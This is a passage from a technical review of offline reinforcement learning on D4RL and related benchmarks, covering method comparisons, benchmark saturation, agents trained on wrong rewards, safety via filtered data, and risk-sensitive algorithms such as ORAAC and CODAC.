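| Hopper medium | 52.9 | 56.9 | 67.6 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 66.3 | 99.6 |
| Walker2d medium | 75.3 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 81.8 | 83.7 | 72.5 | 78.3 | 92.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 36.6 | 40.6 | 36.6 | 38.1 | 44.6 | 45.5 | 44.2 | 42.4 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 18.1 | 75.9 | 82.7 | 97.5 | 60.9 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 26.0 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 49.5 | 81.8 | 77.2 | 73.9 | 90.0 |
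| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 55.2 | 92.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 91.6 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 52.5 | 110.9 | 107.6 | 103.3 | 98.0 | 105.4 | 91.5 | 116.1 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 107.5 | 109.0 | 108.1 | 113.0 | 110.1 | 108.8 | 109.6 | 109.1 |

The methods score similarly on the medium data. Averaged over the three robots, plain cloning scores 57 and IQL, the best method, scores 64. 10% BC, which clones only the top tenth of episodes, scores 58, because every episode comes from the same policy and the top tenth shows much the same behaviour as the rest.

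On medium-replay, plain cloning averages 27, while every other method in the table averages at least 59. Cloning does poorly because it copies the recorded agent's early attempts as readily as its later ones. The average recorded episode would score 15 in Hopper, 27 in HalfCheetah and 15 in Walker2d, and the clones score only 3 to 11 points more.

Learning values also helps somewhat on medium-replay. CQL averages 73 and IQL 71, compared with 60 for 10% BC, although TD3+BC and the one-step method average only 62. In HalfCheetah, 10% BC trains on only the top tenth of episodes, or about 20, while a value-based method can also use the good moments in the other 180.

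On medium-expert data, 10% BC has the highest average (104), and IQL has the lowest of the methods that use rewards (96). The expert supplies far more than a tenth of the data, so the top tenth consists almost entirely of expert episodes. Training on those episodes is close to ordinary imitation of an expert, so a high score on medium-expert data is weak evidence that an algorithm has learned good values.

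Pure expert data suit imitation because they contain few bad examples to copy and few conflicting actions to average. In Fujimoto and Gu's v0 tests, cloning scored 111.5 on Hopper's expert data and TD3+BC scored 112.2. On HalfCheetah, cloning scored 105.2 and TD3+BC 105.7. But on Walker2d, cloning scored 56.0 and TD3+BC 105.7, and the cloning score varied widely between training runs.

Random data have the opposite effect because they contain little worth imitating. On the v2 random data, TD3+BC scored 11.0 on HalfCheetah, 8.5 on Hopper and 1.6 on Walker2d.

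Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that repeated policy improvement also does better than one-step methods on random data. Their main table compares one-step methods on v2 data with the 2020 scores on v0 data. Kostrikov and colleagues criticised this comparison because v0 scores are generally lower. A second test avoids this problem by using the same code and data for both approaches. The table shows averages over the three robots, after tuning in the simulator.

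| Data | One improvement | Repeated improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| Medium | 74.8 | 59.0 |
| Medium-expert | 102.2 | 94.8 |

Random data covers many different actions, which keeps value errors small enough for repeated policy improvement to help. The behaviour policy is also so poor that improving it once achieves little. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed HalfCheetah's random and medium data, a small share of medium episodes was enough for the one-step method to outperform repeated improvement.

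Methods that score similarly on other datasets can score very differently on mixtures of random and expert data. Fujimoto and Gu combined equal numbers of transitions from the v0 random and expert datasets. TD3+BC scored 101.9 in HalfCheetah, 112.2 in Hopper and 28.8 in Walker2d, while CQL scored 73.3, 110.8 and 100.3. They suspect that TD3+BC failed in Walker2d because its imitation term depends on behavior cloning, which was already unreliable there on pure expert data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's scores in HalfCheetah and Walker2d fall as the share of random data rises.

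### Mazes and robotic hands

The methods' scores differ far more on the larger AntMaze tasks than on the walking tasks. The table averages scores over the two v0 datasets for each maze size, using results from the same comparison by Kostrikov and colleagues.

| Maze | BC | 10% BC | Decision Transformer | One-step | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umaze | 50.1 | 56.5 | 56.1 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 |
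| Medium | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 57.5 | 70.6 |
| Large | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 43.6 |

The larger mazes contain few or no recordings of a good route from start to goal, so an agent has to piece one together from parts of different recordings. Decision Transformer and the one-step method do about as well as the other methods on the walking tasks but almost never reach the goal in these mazes.

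One round of improvement is not enough, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the route to the goal passes three junctions, and only one recorded agent in ten takes the correct turn at each. If the goal is worth 1, wrong turns earn nothing and there is no discounting, a one-step method values the start at 0.1³ = 0.001, which errors in the network can easily hide. IQL with τ at 0.9 keeps half the value at each junction, so it values the start at 0.125. With τ at 0.7, that falls to about 0.009. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for the walking tasks but needed 0.9 for AntMaze.

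The same pattern appeared in a small maze with one good recording and 99 random ones. The one-step method's values shrank quickly with distance from the goal and led to a poor policy, while IQL's values stayed close to the correct ones.

TD3+BC fails in the larger mazes even though it uses repeated improvement. One likely reason is that its penalty pulls the robot towards what the recorded agents did at each junction, and most of them were heading for a different goal. IQL also imitates the recorded actions, but it gives little weight to turns that lead away from the robot's goal.

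Kostrikov and colleagues found Adroit and FrankaKitchen much less informative, because most methods did about as well as imitation. On the eight human and cloned Adroit datasets, the v0 scores total 104.5 for behavioral cloning, 93.6 for CQL and 118.1 for IQL. On the three kitchen datasets, they total 154.5 for behavioral cloning, 144.6 for CQL and 159.8 for IQL.

These results weaken an earlier claim by Kumar and colleagues that CQL was the only method to beat behaviour cloning on human demonstrations. CQL scored 37.5 on the human pen data and 43.8 on the complete kitchen data. Those scores are higher than the cloning scores in their table (34.4 and 33.8) but lower than those in the later one (63.9 and 65.0).

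### Unsteady policies behind similar averages

Fujimoto and Gu also ran each finished policy for ten episodes and compared its worst return with its average. The two were close for policies trained online with TD3, but for every offline method they tested, including their own TD3+BC, the worst return was far below the average on many datasets. Randomness in the actions cannot explain this for TD3+BC, whose policy always takes the same action in the same state. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that distribution shift is the cause.

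Performance also varied across the last ten evaluations of the same training run, so the score depended partly on when training stopped. Fujimoto and Gu concluded that this variation casts doubt on using offline agents where safety is critical, and on reporting only average scores.

### Are the locomotion tasks saturated?

Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues (2024) argue in *D5RL* that D4RL is approaching saturation, the point at which the leading methods all score too close to the limit to be distinguished. They object that its walking data come largely from reinforcement learning agents and that its walking robots do not correspond to real machines. They accept that the mazes test stitching, but consider them too limited in difficulty and variety.

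The v2 scores support much of this argument. Summed over the nine walking datasets, CQL scores 698.5, IQL 692.4, the one-step method 684.6, TD3+BC 677.4, Decision Transformer 672.6 and 10% BC 666.2. The highest total is 5% above the lowest. TD3+BC trails CQL by 21 points, which is less than the standard deviation of its own total across training runs. That standard deviation is about 23, calculated from the spread Fujimoto and Gu report and assuming the datasets vary independently.

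A method can score well below 100 and still have little room to improve. No episode in HalfCheetah's medium data would score above 45.0, and the best method in the table scores 48.4. On eight of the nine datasets, the best method comes within nine points of the best recorded episode or exceeds it. The exception is Hopper's medium data, where it falls 32 points short. The best episode is not a strict limit, since a one-step method tuned by Brandfonbrener and colleagues scored 55.6 on HalfCheetah's medium data.

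Rafailov and colleagues built D5RL around simulations of a real four-legged robot and two real robotic arms. In one task, the data show the four-legged robot tracking speeds of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 metres per second, and the agent has to walk at 0.7. The arm tasks use camera images, and the objects, lighting and camera angles vary. Some of the arm data come from 20 hours of new recordings of people operating an arm by remote control.

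Existing methods did well on the walking tasks. On the realistic arm tasks, none of the reinforcement learning methods tested, including TD3+BC, IQL and one with a diffusion policy, reliably beat simple behaviour cloning. High scores on D4RL's walking tasks are therefore a poor guide to how a method will do with camera images and human data. OGBench, another newer benchmark, has longer mazes and more varied arm tasks, and is mainly for agents that receive a goal as an input.

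Saturation also depends on how much tuning a researcher allows. When Jackson and colleagues limited the number of test episodes, the algorithms differed clearly even on the walking tasks. They then combined the two strongest, ReBRAC and IQL, into TD3-AWR, which keeps ReBRAC's value-maximizing term but imitates good recorded actions more strongly than bad ones, as IQL does. At every tuning budget, TD3-AWR did better than ReBRAC on six of nine D4RL datasets and better than IQL on seven. They left CQL out of the software they used to combine methods because they judged its performance too weak to justify its complexity.

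Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using D4RL, but with a wider selection of tasks. Three of their nine datasets come from walking tasks and three from the pen task. The other three are the mixed kitchen data, the large Maze2D maze and the large "diverse" AntMaze. They chose only the pen task from Adroit because algorithms often get either zero or a perfect score on its other tasks.

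Some researchers used a wide selection of D4RL tasks in 2026. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* covers the mazes, Adroit and FrankaKitchen as well as the walking robots. The walking data are still useful for testing a method on data of different quality, as Lin and colleagues did.

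## Why agents trained on wrong rewards can still look safe on D4RL

A high score on D4RL's walking tasks does not always mean an agent has learned from the rewards. Li and colleagues trained offline agents on D4RL data with meaningless or reversed rewards, and many of them still hopped well and rarely fell. An agent may stay upright only because of how the data were recorded, which complicates any comparison of safe and unsafe agents.

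### Replacing the rewards

Li and colleagues used the random, medium, medium-replay, medium-expert and expert v2 datasets for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, 15 in total. They kept the recorded states and actions and changed the rewards in three ways. In the "zero" version, every step earns 0. In the "random" version, each step earns a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the "negated" version, the true reward changes sign, so the agent loses points for moving forward and, in Hopper and Walker2d, for staying upright. They scored all agents with the true reward, using ten training runs per result and 50 test episodes per run.

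Three of their five algorithms are IQL, CQL and Decision Transformer. The other two, ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic) and PSPI, train a value network that works against the policy. In outline, the value network's objectives are

PSPI: minimise E[Q(s, π(s))] + β × (error in the value equation on the data)

ATAC: minimise E[Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a)] + β × (error in the value equation on the data)

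The first term lowers the values of the actions the policy π would choose, in ATAC relative to the value of the recorded action a. The second term keeps the values consistent with the recorded rewards and next states. A smaller β means more pessimism. The policy is then trained to choose actions that still have high values, which are mostly those whose values are tightly constrained by the data.

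For the wrong-reward tests in Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues also deleted the terminal transitions, the steps on which the robot falls. Otherwise the agent would have learned to fall from the negated reward, because at about −3 per step and with γ at 0.99, hopping forever is worth −300, while falling at once is worth −3. After the deletion, a trajectory that ended in a fall stops with no reason recorded. The rewards are wrong, but the dataset was still edited using knowledge of which steps were falls.

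The true reward also influenced the tuning. For every algorithm except Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings on each dataset and each version of the reward, and kept the one with the best true score in the simulator. A user who had only wrong rewards could not choose settings this way.

### How pessimism acts as a hidden constraint

A small grid world from the same paper illustrates the mechanism simply. The agent has to reach a key and avoid lava on a five-by-five grid, where it can step forward, turn left or turn right. The true reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for other moves. An episode lasts 20 steps, and an agent that reaches the key stays there. The dataset contains 100 copies of one perfect episode and 400 copies of an episode that ends in the lava, where the recording stops.

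Behaviour cloning copies the most common action, walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. Li and colleagues compared it with PEVI, a pessimistic method that works backwards from the last step and stores a value for every state and action. PEVI subtracts a penalty for actions with few records and gives the lowest allowed value to anything missing from the data. It reached the key with the best possible return, 0.92, whether it was trained on the true, zero, random or negated rewards.

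With zero rewards, the calculation runs as follows, leaving aside the penalty for rare actions:

1. The perfect episode continues for all 20 steps, so its last state has a value of 0.
2. The other episode stops in the lava. No recorded action leads on from there, so PEVI gives that state its lowest value, which is −1 or less.
3. Both values pass back along their recordings to the point where the two routes part.
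4. The agent compares 0 with −1 or less and takes the route to the key.

The agent has learned only which recorded episodes last longer. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data over the long term a "survival instinct". It helps here because the dataset has a length bias, meaning that its longer episodes are also the better ones. If the lava episodes had run for all 20 steps and the key episodes had stopped early, the same pessimism would have led the agent into the lava.

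Hopper's data have a similar structure, because an episode ends early if the robot falls and otherwise runs to step 1,000. The robot therefore has to stay upright to remain among recorded states for long. For ATAC and PSPI, Li and colleagues set the lower limit on value targets to 2/(1 − γ) times either the lowest reward or −1, whichever is lower. With zero rewards and γ at 0.99, that limit is −200. A posture from which the robot will leave the data in 20 steps could therefore have a value as low as −200 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ −164, compared with 0 for steady hopping. With negated rewards, steady hopping is worth about −300, but the limit is −600 or lower, so leaving the data can still have a lower value than staying upright.

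### Results on each mixture

The table shows ATAC's average scores. The "recordings" column gives the average score of the episodes in the dataset.

| Dataset (v2) | Recordings | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
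| Hopper medium-expert | 64.8 | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Hopper expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker2d random | 0.0 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Walker2d medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 82.7 | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
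| HalfCheetah random | −0.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 27.2 | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper's medium data, ATAC does better with each of the three wrong rewards than with the true one. Length bias is especially strong in this dataset, where an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. The robot in the recorded data falls after 457 steps on average. ATAC lasts 808 steps with the true reward and at least 997 with any of the wrong ones. Deleting the falls from the training data does not explain the whole difference, because ATAC with the true reward still lasts only 840 steps when they are deleted.

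Speed probably explains much of the rest. Dividing ATAC's average return by its average episode length gives about 3.4 points per step with the true reward and 3.0 with the zero reward. The agent trained on the true reward hops faster and falls more often, while the zero reward gives the other agent no incentive for speed.

On medium-replay data, which come from many successive policies and contain many ways to stay upright, agents trained on wrong rewards score lower than those trained on the true reward. The clearest example is PSPI trained with the negated reward on Hopper's medium-replay data. It stays up for all 1,000 steps in every test episode but scores only 31.0, compared with 101.4 with the true reward. A score of 31.0 is a return of about 989, or roughly 1 point per step, the size of Hopper's bonus for being upright, so the robot must be standing almost still. Someone who counted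 only falls would call it perfectly safe. ATAC's score of 30.5 on Hopper's random data has the same explanation, since that agent also earns about 1 point per step.

The reward matters little when the data come from experts. Almost any behavior that stays within such data is expert behavior, so ATAC reaches expert level on all three robots whatever reward it is trained on.

HalfCheetah has no length bias because every episode lasts 1,000 steps. On its medium and medium-replay data, ATAC with wrong rewards scores about as well as behaviour cloning. On medium-expert data it scores only 41 to 46, against 67.9 for cloning. Both the medium and the expert policy survive to the end of every episode, so staying within the data does not favour the expert's behaviour over the medium policy's.

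The other algorithms vary more. The next table compares each algorithm's score under the true reward with its lowest score under the three wrong ones.

| Algorithm | Hopper medium: true | Lowest wrong | Walker2d medium: true | Lowest wrong | Hopper medium-replay: true | Lowest wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 84.8 | 91.5 | 86.8 | 72.7 | 101.5 | 48.1 |
| PSPI | 94.5 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 71.2 | 101.4 | 31.0 |
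| IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 78.4 | 53.3 | 61.0 | 1.5 |
| CQL | 85.0 | 36.9 | 81.4 | 1.2 | 79.7 | 1.9 |
| Decision Transformer | 62.4 | 62.6 | 76.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 60.7 |

The removal of terminal transitions, which record the walker's falls, is a more likely cause of CQL's collapse in Walker2d than the wrong reward. With the true reward and no terminal transitions, CQL scores 2.1 on the medium data, almost the same as the 2.0 it gets with zero rewards. IQL's score also drops under the true reward, from 78.4 to 39.3, when these transitions are removed. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes less stable without them. Removing them barely changes the scores of ATAC and PSPI on this dataset, so those two algorithms give a cleaner test of the reward's effect.

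Decision Transformer's scores hardly change on the two medium datasets. Li and colleagues suggest this is because it does not explicitly maximise return. It predicts recorded actions, so a wrong reward changes only the label attached to each action.

Some individual figures are noisy. For example, on Hopper's medium-expert data with random rewards, PSPI's chosen setting averaged 101.1 in the two tuning runs but only 58.8 in the ten final runs.

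Negating D4RL's reward does not always produce an unsafe agent for comparison. On Hopper's medium data, an agent trained on the negated reward falls less often than one trained on the true reward.

### How much of a score comes from the data

Li and colleagues recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, as a control. Without it, a high score could reflect skill at maximising return or simply the survival instinct. They also propose a number that summarises how much a dataset helps:

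estimated data bias = J\* / (J\* − worst wrong-reward return)

J\* approximates the best possible return, and the other term is the lowest true return among the three agents that an algorithm trains on zero, random and negated rewards. If J\* is 100 and the worst agent returns 80, the estimate is 100 / (100 − 80) = 5. If the worst agent returns 30, it is 100 / (100 − 30) ≈ 1.4. When the worst agent matches or beats J\*, the estimate is infinite.

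With J\* set to a score of 100, the estimate from ATAC's results is about 12 for Hopper's medium data, 1.9 for Hopper's medium-replay data and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium data. CQL's results on the same Hopper medium data give only 1.6, so the estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. A low estimate does not show that the true reward would help. ATAC gets a score of 2.2 on HalfCheetah's random data with every reward, so the estimate is close to its usual minimum of 1 even though the reward makes no difference.

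An earlier measure compares wrong rewards with the true one directly. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, wanted to train agents on rewards inferred from people's choices between pairs of recorded clips. To test such a method, they needed tasks that an agent could not solve with an uninformative reward. They replaced the rewards in 17 D4RL datasets with zeros or with the dataset's average reward and trained AWR, which clones good actions more strongly than bad ones. Their measure is

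degradation = 100 × (true − best uninformative result) / (true − worst uninformative result)

Degradation is the gap between the true-reward result and the best uninformative result, as a percentage of the gap between the true-reward result and the worst uninformative result. The uninformative results are those of the two replacement rewards and of a random policy, and a negative degradation counts as 0. On the medium Maze2D maze, AWR scored 134.6 with the true reward, and the uninformative results ranged from 30.5 to 44.8, so the degradation is 100 × (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5) = 86%. On Hopper's medium-replay data, AWR's return was 1,046 with the true reward and 1,127 with the average reward, so the degradation is 0.

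Only five of the 17 datasets met Shin and colleagues' 20% threshold: the two mazes, Flow's merging task with random data, HalfCheetah's random data and the complete kitchen data. The evidence for including the kitchen data is weak, because its rounded scores with true and zero rewards are both 0.3. An earlier version of the paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), reported the same five datasets with a 25% threshold.

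Zero degradation can also mean that the algorithm failed with every reward. On HalfCheetah's expert data, AWR's return was 468 with the true reward, while the recorded expert averaged more than 10,000. Shin and colleagues conclude that trivial rewards often lead to expert performance on expert data. Their AWR results do not show this, and ATAC's results are better evidence for it.

Their explanation contains part of the later theory. If all rewards are zero, AWR weights all actions equally and becomes behaviour cloning. If every step earns the same positive reward, an episode that ends early has a lower return, so AWR favours actions from longer episodes. In Hopper, agents trained on the average reward did better than agents trained on zero reward on all five datasets, as this explanation predicts. Li and colleagues learned of this work after submitting their own paper and extended the explanation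 to data from poor policies.

In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) combined reward-labelled data with unlabelled data. Simply giving the unlabelled steps a reward of zero often worked well, because the extra data made up for the incorrect labels.

Later work on learning from preferences has moved away from D4RL for this reason. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced new datasets from two collections of robot tasks, Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the Meta-World data because agents cannot learn its tasks from random or constant rewards.

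This property depends on the dataset as well as the simulator. Li and colleagues made their own Meta-World datasets, in which success ended the episode with a terminal flag, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards often still learned the task. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of episodes with the true reward and 92% with the negated one. They note that Meta-World's usual recordings, which all last 500 steps, would not generally have this bias.

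### What the theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that a pessimistic agent trained on a wrong reward will earn close to the best true return and rarely leave the data if three conditions hold. The wrong rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the data must cover everything the best policy does, and slightly relaxing the hidden constraint must not allow a large gain in the wrong reward.

The data must also have a positive bias. This means that any policy that almost never leaves the data, and earns close to the highest wrong reward possible under that restriction, also has a nearly optimal true return. The argument about returns depends mostly on this condition, and nobody can check it from the data without knowing the true reward.

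The algorithm must also be pessimistic enough to do well even if unrecorded actions carry a reward as low as −(K/δ + 2). Here δ is a small tolerance for leaving the data, and K is the largest amount of the wrong reward that an agent could gain by using that tolerance. If K is 1 and δ is 0.01, that reward is −102, while recorded rewards are between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI, MOPO and several other algorithms can meet this condition. Their list omits IQL, CQL and Decision Transformer.

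The safety claim holds without the positive bias. If the data cover only safe states, and some policy can stay among them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, visit only safe states, whatever the reward labels. The behaviour policy does not have to be safe, because researchers can remove unsafe states from the data afterwards.

"High probability" is weaker here than it sounds, because the main theorem discounts later steps. With γ at 0.99, an agent that left the data at step 500 of every episode would have a measured risk of only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007. Li and colleagues also give a version of the theorem for fixed-length episodes. They acknowledge that the theory ignores how hard it may be to find a policy that stays in the data.

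Data can also be biased against what the user wants, as in the earlier example where every recording breaks a speed limit. Li and colleagues warn that training on such data may not produce the right behaviour even with the right reward.

### Removing the costly steps

Li and colleagues tested the safety claim on 16 SafetyGymnasium datasets from DSRL, which record a cost at every step. In these tasks, a simulated point robot or car must press buttons, drive in circles, reach goals or push objects. They deleted every step with a cost above zero and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest, with no other information about cost. They compared the results with the best method designed for constraints on each task, which was given the full data and the cost limit.

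The table shows seven of the 16 datasets. A normalised cost of at most 1 counts as safe.

| Dataset | ATAC reward | ATAC cost | PSPI reward | PSPI cost | Best constrained reward | Best constrained cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| PointButton1 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 0.13 | 1.35 |
| CarPush2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.07 |
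| PointCircle1 | 0.40 | 2.79 | 0.34 | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PointCircle2 | 0.61 | 4.45 | 0.55 | 2.84 | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| CarCircle1 | 0.66 | 5.51 | 0.64 | 5.92 | 0.60 | 1.73 |
| CarCircle2 | 0.64 | 5.96 | 0.64 | 5.99 | 0.66 | 2.53 |

ATAC was safe on nine of the 16 datasets, PSPI on six and the best constrained method on seven. This is a good result for such a simple approach, although it is based on three training runs per dataset and on settings chosen by running agents in the simulator.

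Both algorithms failed on all four circle tasks. ATAC's total cost on CarCircle2 was about 204 per episode, where a normalised cost of 1 equals a total of 34.29. Li and colleagues suggest that these datasets are hard to learn from safely, since other methods struggle with them too. That can't be the whole explanation, because one constrained method was safe on PointCircle1 and earned more reward than either ATAC or PSPI.

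*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) points to a related weakness in imitation. It also trains only on transitions that avoid unsafe states, and clones a policy from them. The cloned policy can still give some probability to behaviour outside the safe data, so the method does not treat it as safe to run and uses it only to constrain a second policy.

Filtering also requires someone to label the harmful steps first. D4RL's terminal flags made it possible to delete falls from the Hopper and Walker2d data, but they don't mark any other kind of harm.

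## Adding random damage to D4RL to test caution

Researchers can simulate harm in D4RL by editing its rewards. Armengol Urpí and colleagues made the simulated robots lose points at random when they ran too fast or leaned too far, to represent the risk of damage. This let them test whether an offline agent avoids behaviour that usually goes well but sometimes goes badly wrong.

Moghimi and Ku (2025) note in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* that in the original walking tasks, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and only the starting state varies. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this lack of randomness and name financial markets, healthcare and advertising as areas where randomness in the environment matters.

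### Averaging the worst episodes

The tests score agents by conditional value at risk (CVaR) as well as by mean return. For the worst fraction q of episodes, CVaR is

CVaR = (1/q) × ∫₀^q F⁻¹(τ) dτ

Here F⁻¹(τ) is the τ-quantile of the return, the value that a fraction τ of episodes fall below. When q is 1, CVaR is the mean return. When q is 0.1 and there are twenty test episodes, it is the average of the two lowest returns. The returns below are invented.

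| Agent | Returns in twenty episodes | Mean | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 in eighteen episodes, then 20 and 0 | 91 | 10 |
| Slow | 80 in eighteen episodes, then 72 and 68 | 79 | 70 |

The fast agent has the higher mean and the slow agent has the higher CVaR. The tail is also harder to measure than the mean. If the fast agent had by luck earned 100 instead of 0 in its worst episode, its mean would have risen only from 91 to 96, but its CVaR would have risen from 10 to 60.

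### The penalty rules

Armengol Urpí and colleagues replaced the reward at each step with

new reward = original reward − penalty × [threshold exceeded] × B

The bracket is 1 if the robot is over the threshold and 0 otherwise. B is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021) used the same rules in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* and added the mixed (medium-replay) data.

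| Robot and data | Threshold | Penalty | Maximum episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium and mixed | Forward speed above 4 | 70 | 200 steps |
| HalfCheetah, expert | Forward speed above 10 | 70 | 200 steps |
| Walker2d, all data | Body pitch beyond 0.5 in either direction | 30 | 500 steps |
| Hopper, all data | Body pitch beyond 0.1 in either direction | 50 | 500 steps |

In Walker2d and Hopper, the episode ends if the pitch passes twice the threshold. The rules apply to the recorded rewards and the simulator used to test the agents. The recorded states and actions stay the same and come from agents that never faced the penalty. In HalfCheetah's expert data, most steps exceed even the higher speed threshold, so a cautious learner has to move towards behaviour that the data cover less well.

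### How ORAAC and CODAC learn the tail

An ordinary value network estimates only the average return, so it cannot distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one with the same average. ORAAC (offline risk-averse actor-critic), the algorithm of Armengol Urpí and colleagues, trains a network Z(s, a; τ) to output any quantile of the return. When τ is 0.1, the training loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the network learns to output a value that about one return in ten falls below. ORAAC can then estimate CVaR by averaging the network's outputs for several values of τ between 0 and 0.1.

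A simpler method assumes that returns follow a bell curve and estimates only its centre and width. Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested one such algorithm on their simulated car, which risks a penalty for speeding. The algorithm underestimated the spread of returns and accelerated as hard as the agent that ignored risk.

To stay near the data, ORAAC proposes an action and then adjusts it, as BCQ does:

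action = b + λ × ξ(s, b)

Here b is the proposed action, and the network ξ learns adjustments to it that raise the CVaR. The constant λ limits the size of these adjustments. With λ near 0, the agent copies the data, including the risky actions, and with λ near 1 it relies on value estimates for actions that the data do not cover. Armengol Urpí and colleagues used λ = 0.25 for most of the robot tasks.

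CODAC (conservative offline distributional actor-critic), from Ma and colleagues, applies the penalty from conservative Q-learning (CQL) to quantiles instead of averages:

minimise α E[log Σ exp Z(s, a′; τ) − Z(s, a; τ)] + (error in the predicted distribution of returns)

As in CQL, the sum runs over possible actions a′, but the average covers quantile levels τ as well as recorded steps. Ma and colleagues proved that, for finite problems where the data include every action in each recorded state, a large enough penalty makes every estimated quantile a lower bound on the true one, with high probability. The estimated CVaR is then also a lower bound on the true CVaR.

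### Results on medium, mixed and expert data

Ma and colleagues trained one version of CODAC to maximise the mean and another to maximise CVaR at 10%. Each cell below gives the mean return, then the CVaR, averaged over five training runs.

| Dataset | CQL | ORAAC | CODAC for the mean | CODAC for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 33 / −15 | 361 / 91 | 339 / −42 | 336 / −28 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 214 / 12 | 307 / 119 | 348 / 149 | 396 / 239 |
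| HalfCheetah expert | −75 / −207 | 598 / 100 | 686 / 123 | 552 / 151 |
| Hopper medium | 878 / 693 | 1,007 / 768 | 994 / 953 | 1,014 / 976 |
| Hopper mixed | 189 / −21 | 876 / 525 | 1,484 / 1,458 | 1,551 / 1,450 |
| Hopper expert | 1,165 / 886 | 1,157 / 767 | 1,293 / 1,024 | 1,271 / 986 |
| Walker2d medium | 1,524 / 1,344 | 1,134 / 663 | 1,537 / 1,159 | 1,121 / 902 |
| Walker2d mixed | 74 / −64 | 222 / −70 | 359 / 106 | 450 / 261 |
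| Walker2d expert | 2,045 / 1,868 | 991 / 109 | 2,170 / 2,035 | 2,057 / 1,889 |

Training CODAC for CVaR improved its CVaR on only five of the nine datasets. Ma and colleagues were surprised by how well the risk-neutral version did, and suggest that mean and tail performance are highly correlated on these datasets. In the table, the method with the highest mean also has the highest CVaR on six of the nine.

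They also found that optimising CVaR sometimes made training unstable, probably because tail estimates vary more. CODAC draws 32 quantile levels at a time, and on average only about three of them fall in the lowest tenth. In their example, Walker2d's medium data, the CVaR version scored 902 and the risk-neutral version 1,159. The standard deviations across runs were 492 and 357, so five runs are too few to tell which version is better. Each run also had only ten test episodes, so its CVaR at 10% is just the return of its worst episode.

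ORAAC's developers, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, report much better results for it, with a CVaR of 1,416 on Hopper's medium data and 1,172 on Walker2d's expert data, compared with 768 and 109 in the table. They tested each agent in the simulator throughout training and kept the version with the best CVaR, which an offline user could not do. This selection probably explains part of the gap.

In those tests, the agent with the higher mean return sometimes had the worse tail return. On Hopper's medium data, BEAR, which ignores risk, had a mean of 1,575 and a CVaR of 1,252, while ORAAC had 1,482 and 1,416. On Walker2d's medium data, ORAAC again had a lower mean but a higher CVaR than BEAR, even though it fell sooner, with episodes averaging 397 steps compared with 468 for BEAR.

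### Why slowing down helps the average too

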